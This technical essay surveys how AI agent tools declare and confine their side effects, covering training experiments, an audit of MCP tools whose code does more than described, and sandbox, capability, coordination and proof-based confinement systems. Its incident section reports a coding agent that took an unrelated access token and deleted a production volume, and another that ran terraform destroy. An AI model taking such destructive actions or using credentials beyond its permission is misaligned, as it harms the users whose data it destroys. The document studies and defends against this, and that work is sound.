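Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a test environment called EffectWorld whose tool declarations include what the protocol's hints leave out. Each tool has one of four effect types: pure (it only computes), read, write, or destructive. It also has an idempotence flag and a footprint, which is a set of patterns for the resources it reads and writes. The patterns can use the call's arguments, as in `event:{event_id}`, which `update_event` reads and writes. The tool `find_events` reads `event:*`, meaning every event.

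In this notation, the author who had read only the description of `clean_archive()` would list `temp:*` as the resources written, and the one who had read the code would add `copy:*`. The second declaration covers all copies, not just the old ones, but it would warn an application that the report's backup was at risk.

Kovalenko and Redchych use the declarations mainly to judge and improve traces. A trace is "effect-safe" if it meets three conditions:

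1. The user confirmed every destructive call beforehand.
2. The agent never repeated a write that isn't idempotent.
3. The agent read the state that each write changes before making the write.

A program checks this by rerunning the recorded calls from a fresh state and looking up what each tool declares. Another program shortens wasteful traces. It treats calls whose footprints don't conflict as independent and so can reorder them, much as a prover uses the frame rule. It accepts a shorter trace only if a rerun ends in the same final state, so it doesn't rely on the declarations alone. The first program likewise marks as failed any run that changed something outside the goal, whatever the tools declare. These precautions are sensible, but a wrong declaration would still distort the three conditions.

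They also trained small models on these traces. The main one was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It was trained on about 21,000 examples, 5,976 from EffectWorld and the rest from public collections. The EffectWorld examples were all office tasks, such as moving meetings and answering email. The first test used new tasks of the same kinds. The second was harder and mixed in unfamiliar kinds of task and irrelevant tools. The third used an online shop whose tools the model had never seen.

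By default, the model saw each tool's name, description and arguments, but not the declarations. It learned to ask before almost every destructive call on office tools, but on the shop's tools it asked less often than before the training. A second version of the training added each tool's effect type and idempotence to its description and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples.

| Qwen3-4B | Familiar office tasks solved | Harder office tasks solved | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks |
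| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 52.6% | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained, declarations hidden | 99.2% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Trained, effect types shown | 99.2% | 81.2% | 83.9% | 19 |

Showing the trained model the declarations reduced its unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds from 24 to 19, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The untrained model made only 7 without declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the trained model having tied the habit of asking to particular tool names, a link that renaming a third of the examples wasn't enough to break. Three other small models they tested also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training than before, which fits this explanation.

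The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because the second version also renamed tools. Each version was trained only once. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger models might make better use of the same information. The model also never saw the footprints, so it is still unknown whether an agent that could read `copy:*` in a tool's definition would be less likely to delete the original file.

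## How often tools do more than they declare

Counting annotations shows what servers declare, but checking whether a tool behaves as declared requires reading its code or running it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the code of 17,030 tools and compare it with the definition that agents see for each tool.

### What counts as an undeclared effect

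Their definition has two halves. Let Φ_claim be the functionality that a tool's description claims and Φ_act the functionality in its code. Let Ψ_claim be the set of effects on the environment that the description discloses, and Ψ_act the set that the code produces. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The condition on the right means that at least one actual effect is not claimed. "Description" here covers the tool's name, input schema and text, but not its annotations.

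The condition on effects works like a modifies clause in Dafny, except that a reader has to work out the claimed set of effects from an English sentence. For `clean_archive()`, the claimed set contains only the removal of temporary files, but the actual set also contains the deletion of old copies, so the tool is inconsistent.

The paper opens with an illustration of why even a weather lookup can need a list of its changes. Besides fetching the forecast, the tool saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics event. The developer may have had harmless reasons for all three.

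Shi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of undeclared effect. Their invented examples all concern a tool described as "Search local files by name", and they also give real cases:

| Kind | Invented file-search tool | Real tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State change | also lets every user write to the searched folder | saves generated code to a file, and also makes the file executable |
| Data leakage | also uploads the search text to a remote server | offers to convert a "local" PDF, but uploads it to an outside service |
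| Resource use | first builds an index of the whole disk | returns a document's text, but also saves intermediate results as files |

The kinds overlap. The saved intermediate files change the state, but the paper classes them as resource use because they can pile up and fill the disk. Heavy processor use changes nothing that most frame conditions would cover. The formal definition counts it only above a cost threshold, and the paper sets no number for that threshold, so the model has to judge what is excessive.

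### Reading the code and asking twice

The study covers 2,214 servers written in Python, from an earlier collection that drew on several marketplaces. A program called DCIChecker analyzes each tool's code without running it. It finds the tool's main function, follows its calls to other functions in the same project, down to three layers, and bundles this code with a list of sensitive calls such as network requests and file deletions.

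The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges each pair of description and code twice, once with a prompt to find pairs in which the code is faithful to the description and once with a prompt to find pairs in which it deviates. If both answers give the same label, including the same kind of inconsistency, that label stands. Otherwise the model gets a third prompt, which contains both lines of reasoning and instructions to arbitrate between them and consider whether an alleged inconsistency is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick".

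The reason for the two prompts becomes clear from a sample of 400 tools that people also checked. They judged 197 of these inconsistent.

| Method | Tools flagged | Correctly flagged | Inconsistent tools missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that looks for faithful code | 97 | 93 | 104 |
| Prompt that looks for deviations | 250 | 197 | 0 |
| Both prompts, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 5 |

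The same model flagged more than two and a half times as many tools from the same code when the prompt asked for deviations. The two prompts produced conflicting answers for 153 of the 400 tools, which the arbitration prompt resolved. A survey that used only one prompt could have reported a very different rate.

### From 1,907 tools to 473

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. Of the other 17,030, it flagged 1,907 (11.2%) as having descriptions inconsistent with their code. The paper reports 9.93% because it divides by all 19,200 tools. The most common fault, found in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that promised something the code doesn't do. The audit of benchmark tools also found mostly missing behaviour.

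Undeclared effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the 1,907 inconsistent tools. That is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of all 17,030.

This is compatible with the audit, which found no excess change in 34 benchmark tools. If 2.8% of such tools made an excess change and the auditors always noticed it, they would find none in 34 tools about 38% of the time (0.972³⁴).

Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main fault, so the figure of 473 leaves out tools whose undeclared effects were not their main fault. Many tools have more than one fault. For example, one tool is described as running SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but it executes any SQL it receives and commits the result, so a call could empty a table. The paper labels it with both an overclaimed function and an undeclared state change. Of the eight real cases that the paper describes in detail, six have an undeclared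 effect, and five of those six also have a mismatch in functionality, which is listed first. If the first label is the main one, only one of the six would be among the 473. Eight hand-picked cases can't be used to correct the figure, but the number of tools with some undeclared effect could be much higher than 473. It can't exceed the 1,907 that the detector flagged, unless the detector missed some.

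The prompts also define a state change more narrowly than the paper's taxonomy does. They cover permanent changes "when description implies read-only", which doesn't apply to `clean_archive()` because its description includes removing files. A model that followed the prompt closely might class the deletion of old copies as an undeclared function, which would put the tool outside the 473, or it might not flag the tool at all. The published labels are sometimes broader than the prompts' definition. The tool that makes its saved file executable has a state-change label, even though its description implies writing.

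The calculation also excludes the 2,170 tools without descriptions. Strictly speaking, almost any effect they have is undeclared, since an agent sees only a name and a list of arguments. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realise that the Python software for building servers takes a tool's description from a comment in the code, and that without the comment, the tool has no description.

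The method raises the estimate in two ways. A model reading code can flag an effect in a branch that never runs, as AutoFrame did when it listed everything a procedure might modify. For some of the 473 tools, the only extra effect is heavy resource use, which a user may not regard as a change.

The faults also cluster by server. Only 183 servers had three or more inconsistent tools, but they supplied 1,150 of the 1,907 inconsistent tools. In servers with several, about two-thirds of the inconsistent tools shared the server's most common type of fault, perhaps because one developer wrote them from the same template. This clustering affects the risk for a particular agent. If an agent had 20 tools, each from a different randomly chosen server, the chance that at least one had an undeclared effect as its main fault would be about 43%. If all 20 came from one server, the chance would probably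 be lower, but an agent that met one such tool would be more likely to meet several.

### How many inconsistent tools the detector missed

Shi and colleagues report a precision of 96% (the share of flagged tools that are actually inconsistent) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flags). Because of how they drew their sample of 400, only the precision can be extended to the whole survey.

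They chose 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. People found 192 inconsistent tools in the flagged group and 5 in the other, and 192 out of 197 is 97.5%. In the survey as a whole, though, the detector passed nearly eight times as many tools as it flagged. Each miss in the sample therefore represents many more tools than each correct flag does:

| | Flagged tools | Passed tools |
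| --- | --- | --- |
| In the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Really inconsistent, in the sample | 192 (96%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| In the survey | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Really inconsistent, estimated for the survey | 1,831 | 378 |

The detector's recall over the survey is then about 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or 83%. The estimated share of inconsistent tools rises from 11.2% to 13.0%.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for 5 misses in 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to between 125 and 870 missed tools and a recall between 68% and 94%. The reported 97.5% is above that recall range.

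The paper doesn't break the five misses down by type, so we can only bound their effect on the 2.8% figure. If 96% of the 473 tools are correctly flagged, 454 remain. If a quarter of the missed tools also had undeclared effects as their main fault, the total would be about 550, or 3.2% of tools. If all of them did, it would be about 830, or 4.9%. The correction matters, but "a few per cent" is still a fair summary.

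The sample may also exaggerate DCIChecker's advantage over its competitors. MCPDiff, an earlier detector that Shi and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, caught only 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools. But 192 of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, while a tool that only MCPDiff could catch had little chance of being included.

A second test avoids this problem. The researchers started from 280 consistent tools, had a language model write inconsistent versions, and had an expert pick the best version of each. DCIChecker caught 119 of the 120 with undeclared effects, against 66 for MCPDiff. This is strong evidence that DCIChecker recognises an undeclared effect when the effect is in the code it is given. But the altered tools may have been easier to check than real ones, since a fault that a model invents to fit a category is likely to be a clear example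 of it.

### Effects outside the code

The people who checked the sample judged the same pairs of description and extracted code as the model. Both would probably have missed any effect that isn't in the extracted code, so it wouldn't appear among the five misses.

Some effects may be in functions the detector didn't reach. Of 9,975 tools whose call chains the researchers measured, 1,537 reached the limit of three layers. The researchers defend the limit by noting that only 4.7% of the calls at that depth lead to further functions in the same project, which is a good argument that they collected nearly all of the project's own code. But 43.3% of the calls at that depth lead to external libraries, whose code is also missing from the bundle.

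Remote services are a bigger gap. Shi and colleagues counted 7,562 sensitive calls in the tools, of which 3,606, nearly half, were network calls. For such a call, the model has access to at most the address and the data sent. If `delete(f)` were a single web request to a storage company, its code would be the same whether or not the company also deleted the file's comments, shared links or backups.

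The survey also covers only Python servers, which make up nearly 40% of working servers, according to the paper. The rate for other languages is unknown.

### Two deletions that took the backups with them

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is an example of an effect inside a remote service. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes what the customer saw. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the cloud provider Railway, gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

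On 24 April, PocketOS's coding agent hit a credential mismatch while working in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage attached to a service. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a request with one operation, `volumeDelete`, and one argument, the volume's identifier. Both accounts reproduce the request, which contains nothing about backups.

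The volume held the production database. Its loss was a disaster but not an undeclared effect, because the request named the volume and asked for its deletion. The agent misunderstood what the volume was. When asked afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because, as Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* cautions, such systems produce text from patterns.

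According to Crane, the backups disappeared with the volume, and the latest one he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the request set off a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". Railway also kept separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Whether the backups were "deleted" therefore depends on what the word means, because the customer could no longer list or restore them, but a copy survived in storage that only the provider could reach.

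Railway had disclosed the effect. The caveats on its *Backups* documentation page include the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quoted it in his post, about a day after the deletion, and complained that it was buried. A customer would have assumed a false frame condition, that the call leaves backups unchanged, and neither the operation's name nor its argument indicated otherwise.

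Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. A user who knew only the dashboard would have expected the same delay from the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the backups. The same request with the same argument now has a different effect, so a specification that was accurate in early April would be out of date by May.

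Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access. Both sides agree on the request, its immediate effect and the loss of the visible backups. Railway had good reason to dispute those facts if it could, so they are about as well established as they can be without access to the logs.

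A similar deletion happened two months earlier at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer involved, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. He was moving a new website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he had put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, although the agent, Claude Code, had recommended keeping them apart.

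The deletion took several steps, and most of them looked reasonable at the time:

1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and started to create everything again.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the old one.
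4. The agent decided that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev didn't stop it.

The command, as Grigorev reports it, didn't name any resources. It removes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the production system. The command deleted the database, its private network, the load balancers and other servers, and the database's automated snapshots disappeared too. AWS support later found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the database's tables had 1,943,200 rows.

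Grigorev writes that he hadn't expected the snapshots to be deleted with the database, and he doesn't discuss whether AWS's documentation warned about this. He reports that, according to AWS support, the request clearly told AWS to delete everything. If so, the effect was declared in the request to AWS but not in the command. Terraform had turned a two-word command into detailed requests, and the instruction to remove the snapshots may have been in those requests, where neither Grigorev nor anyone reading the agent's trace would have seen it.

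The evidence here is weaker than for PocketOS. Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware both covered the deletion, but Tom's Hardware worked from Grigorev's own account, and AWS's side comes only through him. But he blames himself, so he has little obvious motive to invent the part about the snapshots.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent ran | `volumeDelete` with one volume's identifier | `terraform destroy`, with no resource named |
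| What it was meant to remove | a staging volume, by the agent's account | duplicates from earlier that evening |
| What else disappeared | the volume's backups, along with the production data on it | the production system and the database's snapshots |
| Disclosed in the provider's documentation | yes, in a list of caveats | not covered in Grigorev's account |
| Outcome | Railway recovered the data by 27 April | AWS restored a snapshot after 24 hours |

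### Cases and rates

Neither deletion would have entered the survey, because neither agent used an MCP tool. But suppose a developer wrote an MCP tool called `delete_volume`, with the description "Delete a volume", that sent Railway the same request. DCIChecker would find a single network request that matched the description and would probably count the tool as consistent, as it did with 15,123 tools in the survey. A better prompt or a larger sample of code wouldn't change that result, because the cascade happens in Railway's system.

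A case report can capture effects of this kind because the person who suffered them looked at the result rather than the code. Grigorev's report also records the order of events, which matters because the harm came from replacing one file between two steps. The Terraform command, the state file and the agent's instructions would each have looked fine on their own, so a survey that examines tools one at a time would miss the problem.

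Case reports can't show what proportion of deletion requests affect more than they state. Agents have presumably deleted a great many volumes and databases without losing a backup anyone wanted, and nobody writes posts about those. Nor do people write posts about a stray folder of intermediate files, though a survey would count it. Published reports tend to involve large losses and an author willing to describe them, so even a hundred more like Crane's would not give the proportion.

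The survey does have a denominator, but it is the number of tools in a marketplace, so a tool that agents call thousands of times a day counts the same as one that nobody has ever called. The survey also doesn't measure how much damage an undeclared effect does. An average that includes weather lookups and PDF converters is little help to a user who wants to know the risk from a deletion tool.

A tester could measure how often deleting a database also deletes its backups, as happened to PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, without waiting for more accidents. She would open accounts with a few dozen providers, create a small database with a backup at each, delete the database through the provider's API, and list what remained. She would have to repeat the test periodically, since a provider can change what a deletion removes within a week, as Railway did.

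## Systems that confine a call to its declared footprint

A program that confines a call blocks any operation outside the footprint when the tool attempts it, much as a heap command faults outside its footprint. Nobody has to find out beforehand what those operations are, so repeated tests are unnecessary, at least for the code the program controls.

Several systems from 2026 give each call or each agent a declared footprint. Only some of them enforce it on the tool's own code.

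### A sandbox around each effect

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a system from Brown University that combines code analysis with small sandboxes inside each tool. Their example is a tool called `write_file(path, content)`, whose code also sends usage statistics over the network, including the length of the content. The description doesn't mention the statistics. The system handles the tool in five steps:

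1. An analyser reads the tool's code without running it and summarises its effects in a "synopsis". Here the synopsis lists a file write that depends on the path and the content, and a network write that depends on the content.
2. The server sends the synopsis to the client, the program that runs the agent. The client has a policy, for example that file editing may write only inside `~/workspace`, and that no tool may write to the network while the session contains sensitive data.
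3. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the policy. In a sensitive session, the network write is enough to reject the call. The file write is harder to judge, because the path is known only when the tool runs and the analyser has to assume that it could be any path.
4. The tool's developer therefore replaces the ordinary write function with a sandboxed one, which takes a list of permitted paths and fails on any other path. The client sends a new list with each call.
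5. A second pass of the analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that no code can alter the list on its way there.

The client doesn't need to trust the developer to use the sandboxes properly, because step 5 checks this. But the client does need to know that the server is running the code that the analyser read. For this, Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program a machine is running. Their prototype consists of an analyser for tools written in Rust, a sandbox library and a modified client.

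One experiment recorded three sessions in which a model used a real server for coding tools, then replayed them under four kinds of protection. Each session had a harmless version and a harmful one. In one harmful version, a file that the agent publishes with the rest of a project contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
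| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to `.bashrc`, a settings file. Writes to such files are usually suspicious, and a fixed policy can't be relaxed for one request. Code analysis, used by itself, also blocked the session because it couldn't rule out writes elsewhere.

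The researchers chose these six sessions and planted the hidden statistics in one of them. The prototype also assumes an oracle that supplies the right policy for every call. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can separate harmless calls from harmful ones when the policy is right, but not how often a real policy would be right.

### Access rights in a program's types

A compiler can make a similar check if the language records access rights in its types. In such a language, code can reach a folder only through a capability, a value that stands for the right to use that folder, and a function's type shows which capabilities it may use. Scala has an experimental feature of this kind, called capture checking.

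Suppose an agent writes its own clean-up code instead of calling `clean_archive()`, and the program that runs the code supplies a capability only for the temporary files. Code that deletes an old copy needs a capability it doesn't have, so the compiler rejects it before any of it runs. A sandbox checks each operation as it happens, so it might stop the code after some files are already gone.

The guarantee holds only if code cannot bypass the language's type system. Rust, for example, lets any function open a file without showing this in the function's type, so an analyser for Rust tools has to look for such calls. Types also cover only the code that the compiler checks. If the agent's code runs a shell command, the capability for running commands covers everything the command might do.

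### Declared objects and undo scripts

Lyu and colleagues' software, CoAgent, uses footprints to coordinate agents that work on the same system. It sits between the agents and the shared state, and is meant to produce the same result as if the agents had run one after another. Every tool registers with a list of the objects it reads and writes. These objects form a tree that contains real items such as files and broader ones such as a whole cluster.

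CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch, and the ranks fix the order that the result has to match:

- A read returns the value that agents of the same or lower rank have left, even if a higher-ranked agent has already written a newer one.
- A write normally takes effect at once, because a live cluster has no private buffer to hold it in. If a higher-ranked agent has already written to the same object, CoAgent undoes that write where necessary, so that the result matches the ranks.
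- If a write changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies that agent, and its language model decides what to redo.

On the cluster with the faulty software image, the agent that made the test copy had the higher rank. When the other agent repaired the image, CoAgent sent a notification, and the higher-ranked agent corrected its copy with one more call. Both finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other.

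A write may destroy the information needed to undo it, so each CoAgent tool that writes has three parts. The first saves that information, the second performs the write, and the third restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, the first part saves the schema and the rows. Some effects, such as an email or a payment, can't be undone, so CoAgent holds those calls back until every lower-ranked agent has finished.

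Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks they built to conflict, running each pair ten times. Without coordination, 13% of runs ended correctly. With CoAgent, the share of correct runs was about 5% lower than when the agents ran one after another, and the runs were 1.4 times as fast. In five of the 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

In another experiment, agents had 71 cluster-repair tasks and no tools to start with. A separate language model, the ToolSmith, wrote tools on request, including their footprints and undo scripts. It ended up with 25 tools, and agents that used them solved 63 tasks, against 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. This suggests the tools were useful, but solving a task doesn't require an accurate footprint. The ToolSmith can read the cluster but not change it, so it can't run a new tool to check whether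 the tool's footprint is complete.

CoAgent limits what an agent can ask for. The agent fills in the slots of a fixed request, and CoAgent ties each slot to a declared object, so the agent can't direct a tool at an undeclared object. But CoAgent doesn't place a similar limit on what the target system does with the request. The proof that the result matches the ranks assumes that every action stays inside its declared footprint. If a tool writes somewhere else, CoAgent doesn't detect any conflict there, notifies nobody, and has no undo script for the change.

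### Roles that own certain fields

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) assigns footprints to agents instead of tools. The state is a record with a fixed list of named fields. A human expert describes the subject area, such as the rules for billing drug tests to a public health programme, and a language model derives the agents' roles from that description. A role's footprint is the set of fields its tasks read or write. In the billing example, one agent sees the claims history, and another tracks how long the patient has been abstinent.

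Each agent receives only its own fields and returns a proposed action. A separate program, the meta-agent, can read the whole record. It computes the record the action would produce and checks it against a list of invariants, which are statements that must be true of every state. If they all hold, it commits the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or passes it to a person. It logs every decision.

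In Sterling's introductory example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, so either purchase fits the budget but both together exceed it. Neither agent can see the other's plans. The meta-agent accepts whichever proposal comes first and rejects the other.

Sterling proves that if the first record satisfies every invariant, no sequence of proposals can lead to a record that breaks one. The proof is simple because only the meta-agent changes the record, and it checks each new record before changing it. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, according to Sterling, who corrected errors in earlier versions.

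The paper also has a proposition about confinement, which is weaker than a frame condition. According to the proposition, an agent makes the same proposal in any two states that agree on its role's fields, given the same outside answers, and making a proposal changes nothing. Neither part limits which fields an approved action changes, although the main text describes the result as meaning that agents can affect only their own fields. The function that computes the new record takes the whole record as input and may alter any of it, so an action by the billing agent could change the patient's abstinence data if the new record satisfied the invariants.

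The invariants can't directly rule this out, because each one is a condition on a single state and a frame condition compares two. But the meta-agent has both records, so a small addition would be enough. Write s for the record before the action and s′ for the proposed one. For an action by role r, the meta-agent would also check:

s′.f = s.f for every field f outside the footprint of r

This check would have to account for ramifications. In the billing record, the patient's abstinence tier depends on the number of days without a positive test, which is a separate field. A role that may write the days field has to be allowed to write the tier field as well.

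### A proof before every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove that each call is acceptable before the call runs. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and controls the tools. The agent submits each call with a proof that a computer can check, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

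Every tool has a transition model, written D(i, s, s′). It lists the states s′ that may occur at any time during a call with input i that starts in state s, including those caused by outside events. The contract is a condition C on states. The agent must prove two things about every state s that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see:

1. The model includes at least one state s′ for this call.
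2. C(s′) is true of every state s′ that the model includes.

Without the first requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would trivially satisfy the second. What the agent sees may be out of date by the time the call runs, so the proof must also cover the Airlock's own actions in between.

The tool that sends a document d to a recipient r shows where the frame condition comes in. Let Sent(s) be the set of document-recipient pairs disclosed so far. The model is:

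Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}

The second half is a frame condition because it means the call discloses nothing except d to r. Suppose the contract requires that Sent(s) contain only allowed pairs. The earlier pairs are allowed because s satisfies the contract, so the agent only has to prove that (d, r) is allowed. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, the agent can't prove that the new pair is allowed, and the Airlock refuses the call.

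If the tool also sent a copy of every document to a logging company, the model would be false. The agent could still prove that (d, r) is allowed, the Airlock would accept the proof, and the passport would reach the logging company.

Ciliberto and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly:

1. The proof checker accepts only true statements.
2. Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can pass through.
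3. The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies it and keeps it satisfied between calls.
4. The Airlock runs as designed.
5. The recorded state remains a correct description of the world.
6. If the recorded state satisfies the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.
7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

Whatever the agent does, the first four assumptions imply that the recorded state always satisfies the contract, and adding the fifth and sixth implies that the world also stays safe. The seventh lets the parties justify the others once, without studying the particular agent. The parties can prove the third from the models, and also the sixth once they have defined safety. The second and fifth depend on how the real tools and services behave.

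The paper also provides its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. This is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It leaves open how often agents could prove that their useful calls are acceptable, and how accurate the models of real tools would be.

### What each would do about `clean_archive()`

The systems differ in what they treat as the heap and in what happens when a tool goes beyond its footprint:

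| System | Counterpart of the heap | What happens outside the footprint | Who writes the footprint | What remains assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxed effects (Adam and colleagues) | files and network addresses | the operation fails | the user, the application or a language model, for each call | the policy is right, and the server runs the analysed code |
| Capability types | whatever the capabilities stand for | the code doesn't compile | whoever hands out the capabilities | the code can't get around the types |
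| CoAgent (Lyu and colleagues) | a tree of objects | the agent can't request it, but the target system may do it | whoever registers the tool, often a language model | every action stays in its footprint |
| Roles (Sterling) | the fields of a record | an agent can't read it, but an approved action may change it | a language model, from an expert's description | the record matches the world |
| Proofs (Ciliberto and colleagues) | the state named in the contract | the call runs if the model omits the effect | the parties and the authors of the tool models | the models cover what the tools do |

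On 5 May, `clean_archive()` is about to delete the 64-day-old copy of `report.txt`. Suppose that Sterling's invariants require every file to exist either in the store or in the archive, and that the contract for the Airlock requires the archive to keep its copy of the report. The outcome depends on whether the footprint's author relied on the tool's description or its code:

| System | Footprint from the description | Footprint from the code |
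| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxed effects | the deletion fails | the copy is deleted |
| Capability types | the code doesn't compile | the copy is deleted |
| CoAgent | the copy is deleted, and the undo script restores only temporary files | the copy is deleted, and CoAgent can restore it until the agent's session ends |
| Roles | the copy is deleted, and the record still lists it | the copy is deleted, and the meta-agent later refuses to delete the live report |
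| Proofs | the copy is deleted | the call is refused |

The sandbox and the proofs give opposite results in both columns because a sandbox's footprint limits what the code can do, while the Airlock's model, like a successor state axiom, is a claim about what the code does. An author who has read only the description lets the sandboxed code change the temporary files and nothing else, which protects the old copies even though she doesn't know they are in danger. If she leaves an effect out of the Airlock's model, the agent can prove that an unsafe call is safe.

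CoAgent and Sterling's meta-agent wouldn't stop this deletion, but with accurate footprints they would keep a useful record of it. Sterling's meta-agent would also refuse the clean-up if the archive contained the only copy of a file, as it does for `plan.txt`.

A developer could combine the two approaches by running the Airlock's tools in sandboxes that enforce the frame conditions in their models. If `clean_archive()` ran in a sandbox that allowed changes only to temporary files, a model based on its description would be accurate about the copies. As described, the Airlock isolates the agent, while the tools keep their own credentials.

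A sandbox that stops a tool halfway can leave its work partly done. `clean_archive()` might have removed half the temporary files before the sandbox stopped it at an old copy. Adam and colleagues discuss the same problem for a series of calls, where a late refusal leaves the earlier changes in place, and suggest grouping calls so that either all of them take effect or none does. For shell commands, their prototype already keeps the changes temporary and checks them when the command exits.

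### Tight and loose footprints

A tight footprint rules out more damage but also more useful work. For `clean_archive()`, suppose the temporary files and the copies are in the same folder. A policy that permits changes to the whole folder allows the tool to delete every copy. A policy that permits only names ending in `.tmp` protects the copies, but the tool fails if it also has to update an index in that folder. If the user wants to delete old copies except those of the report, no name pattern is enough, and someone has to list the files.

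Tight limits also work only if users leave them on. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable a blanket ban on network access, because they need the network for their work. Policies for individual calls reduce this problem, as the `.bashrc` example shows, but they require a correct policy many times a day instead of once. A language model could write these policies from the user's request, but the footprint would then depend on how the model interprets that request.

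CoAgent's experiments include evidence that loose footprints slow agents down. When Lyu and colleagues used the same declarations to lock objects, so that no agent could change what another had read, the agents' broad reads caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the speed gain over running the agents one at a time fell to 4%. CoAgent's notifications tolerate loose footprints better, since an unnecessary notification takes the agent only a little extra reasoning. But they leave the agent to decide how to respond, and five runs went wrong because of this.

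If a transition model is too loose, the agent can't prove that a call leaves the right things unchanged. Suppose the model for `clean_archive()` allows any copy to be lost, because whoever wrote it wasn't sure what the tool does. The agent can never prove that the report's copy survives, so the Airlock blocks every clean-up, even on an archive with no old copies. A more precise model, in which only copies more than 30 days old may disappear, permits that clean-up if the agent can see the age of each copy. The proof still has to allow for a copy that turns 31 days old between the time the agent looks and the time the call runs.

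Sometimes the loose model is the accurate one. If colleagues can delete archive copies by hand at any time, every model has to include that possibility, even the model for a weather lookup. The Airlock's routine also can't guarantee that the copy stays, so a contract that requires the copy to stay can't start. The parties would have to remove the colleagues' access or accept a weaker clause, such as one requiring that the agent's calls delete no copy.

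Sterling's procedure for deriving roles groups tasks whose footprints overlap substantially, gives each group one role, and splits a role further if it includes fields that its tasks don't need. In Sterling's example, a single agent with access to every field would also stay within the budget, but a faulty proposal from that agent could concern anything in the record.

### The boundary of an outside service

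All these mechanisms sit between the agent and the state, for example in a file function, a compiler or a program that forwards calls, and can refuse operations that pass through that point. When the agent sends a request to another company's service, that company's programs make the changes in its own system, using its own access rights. If those changes exceed the declared footprint, no operation fails on the customer's side, because the customer's side only sent a request.

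Adam and colleagues' prototype limits network access by domain name. They point out that this is too coarse, since reading a post on a social network and publishing one may involve the same domain. A filter that could also read the content of requests would separate these two cases. But it wouldn't have let PocketOS delete a volume and keep its backups, because one request deleted both, and the filter could only have blocked or allowed the whole request.

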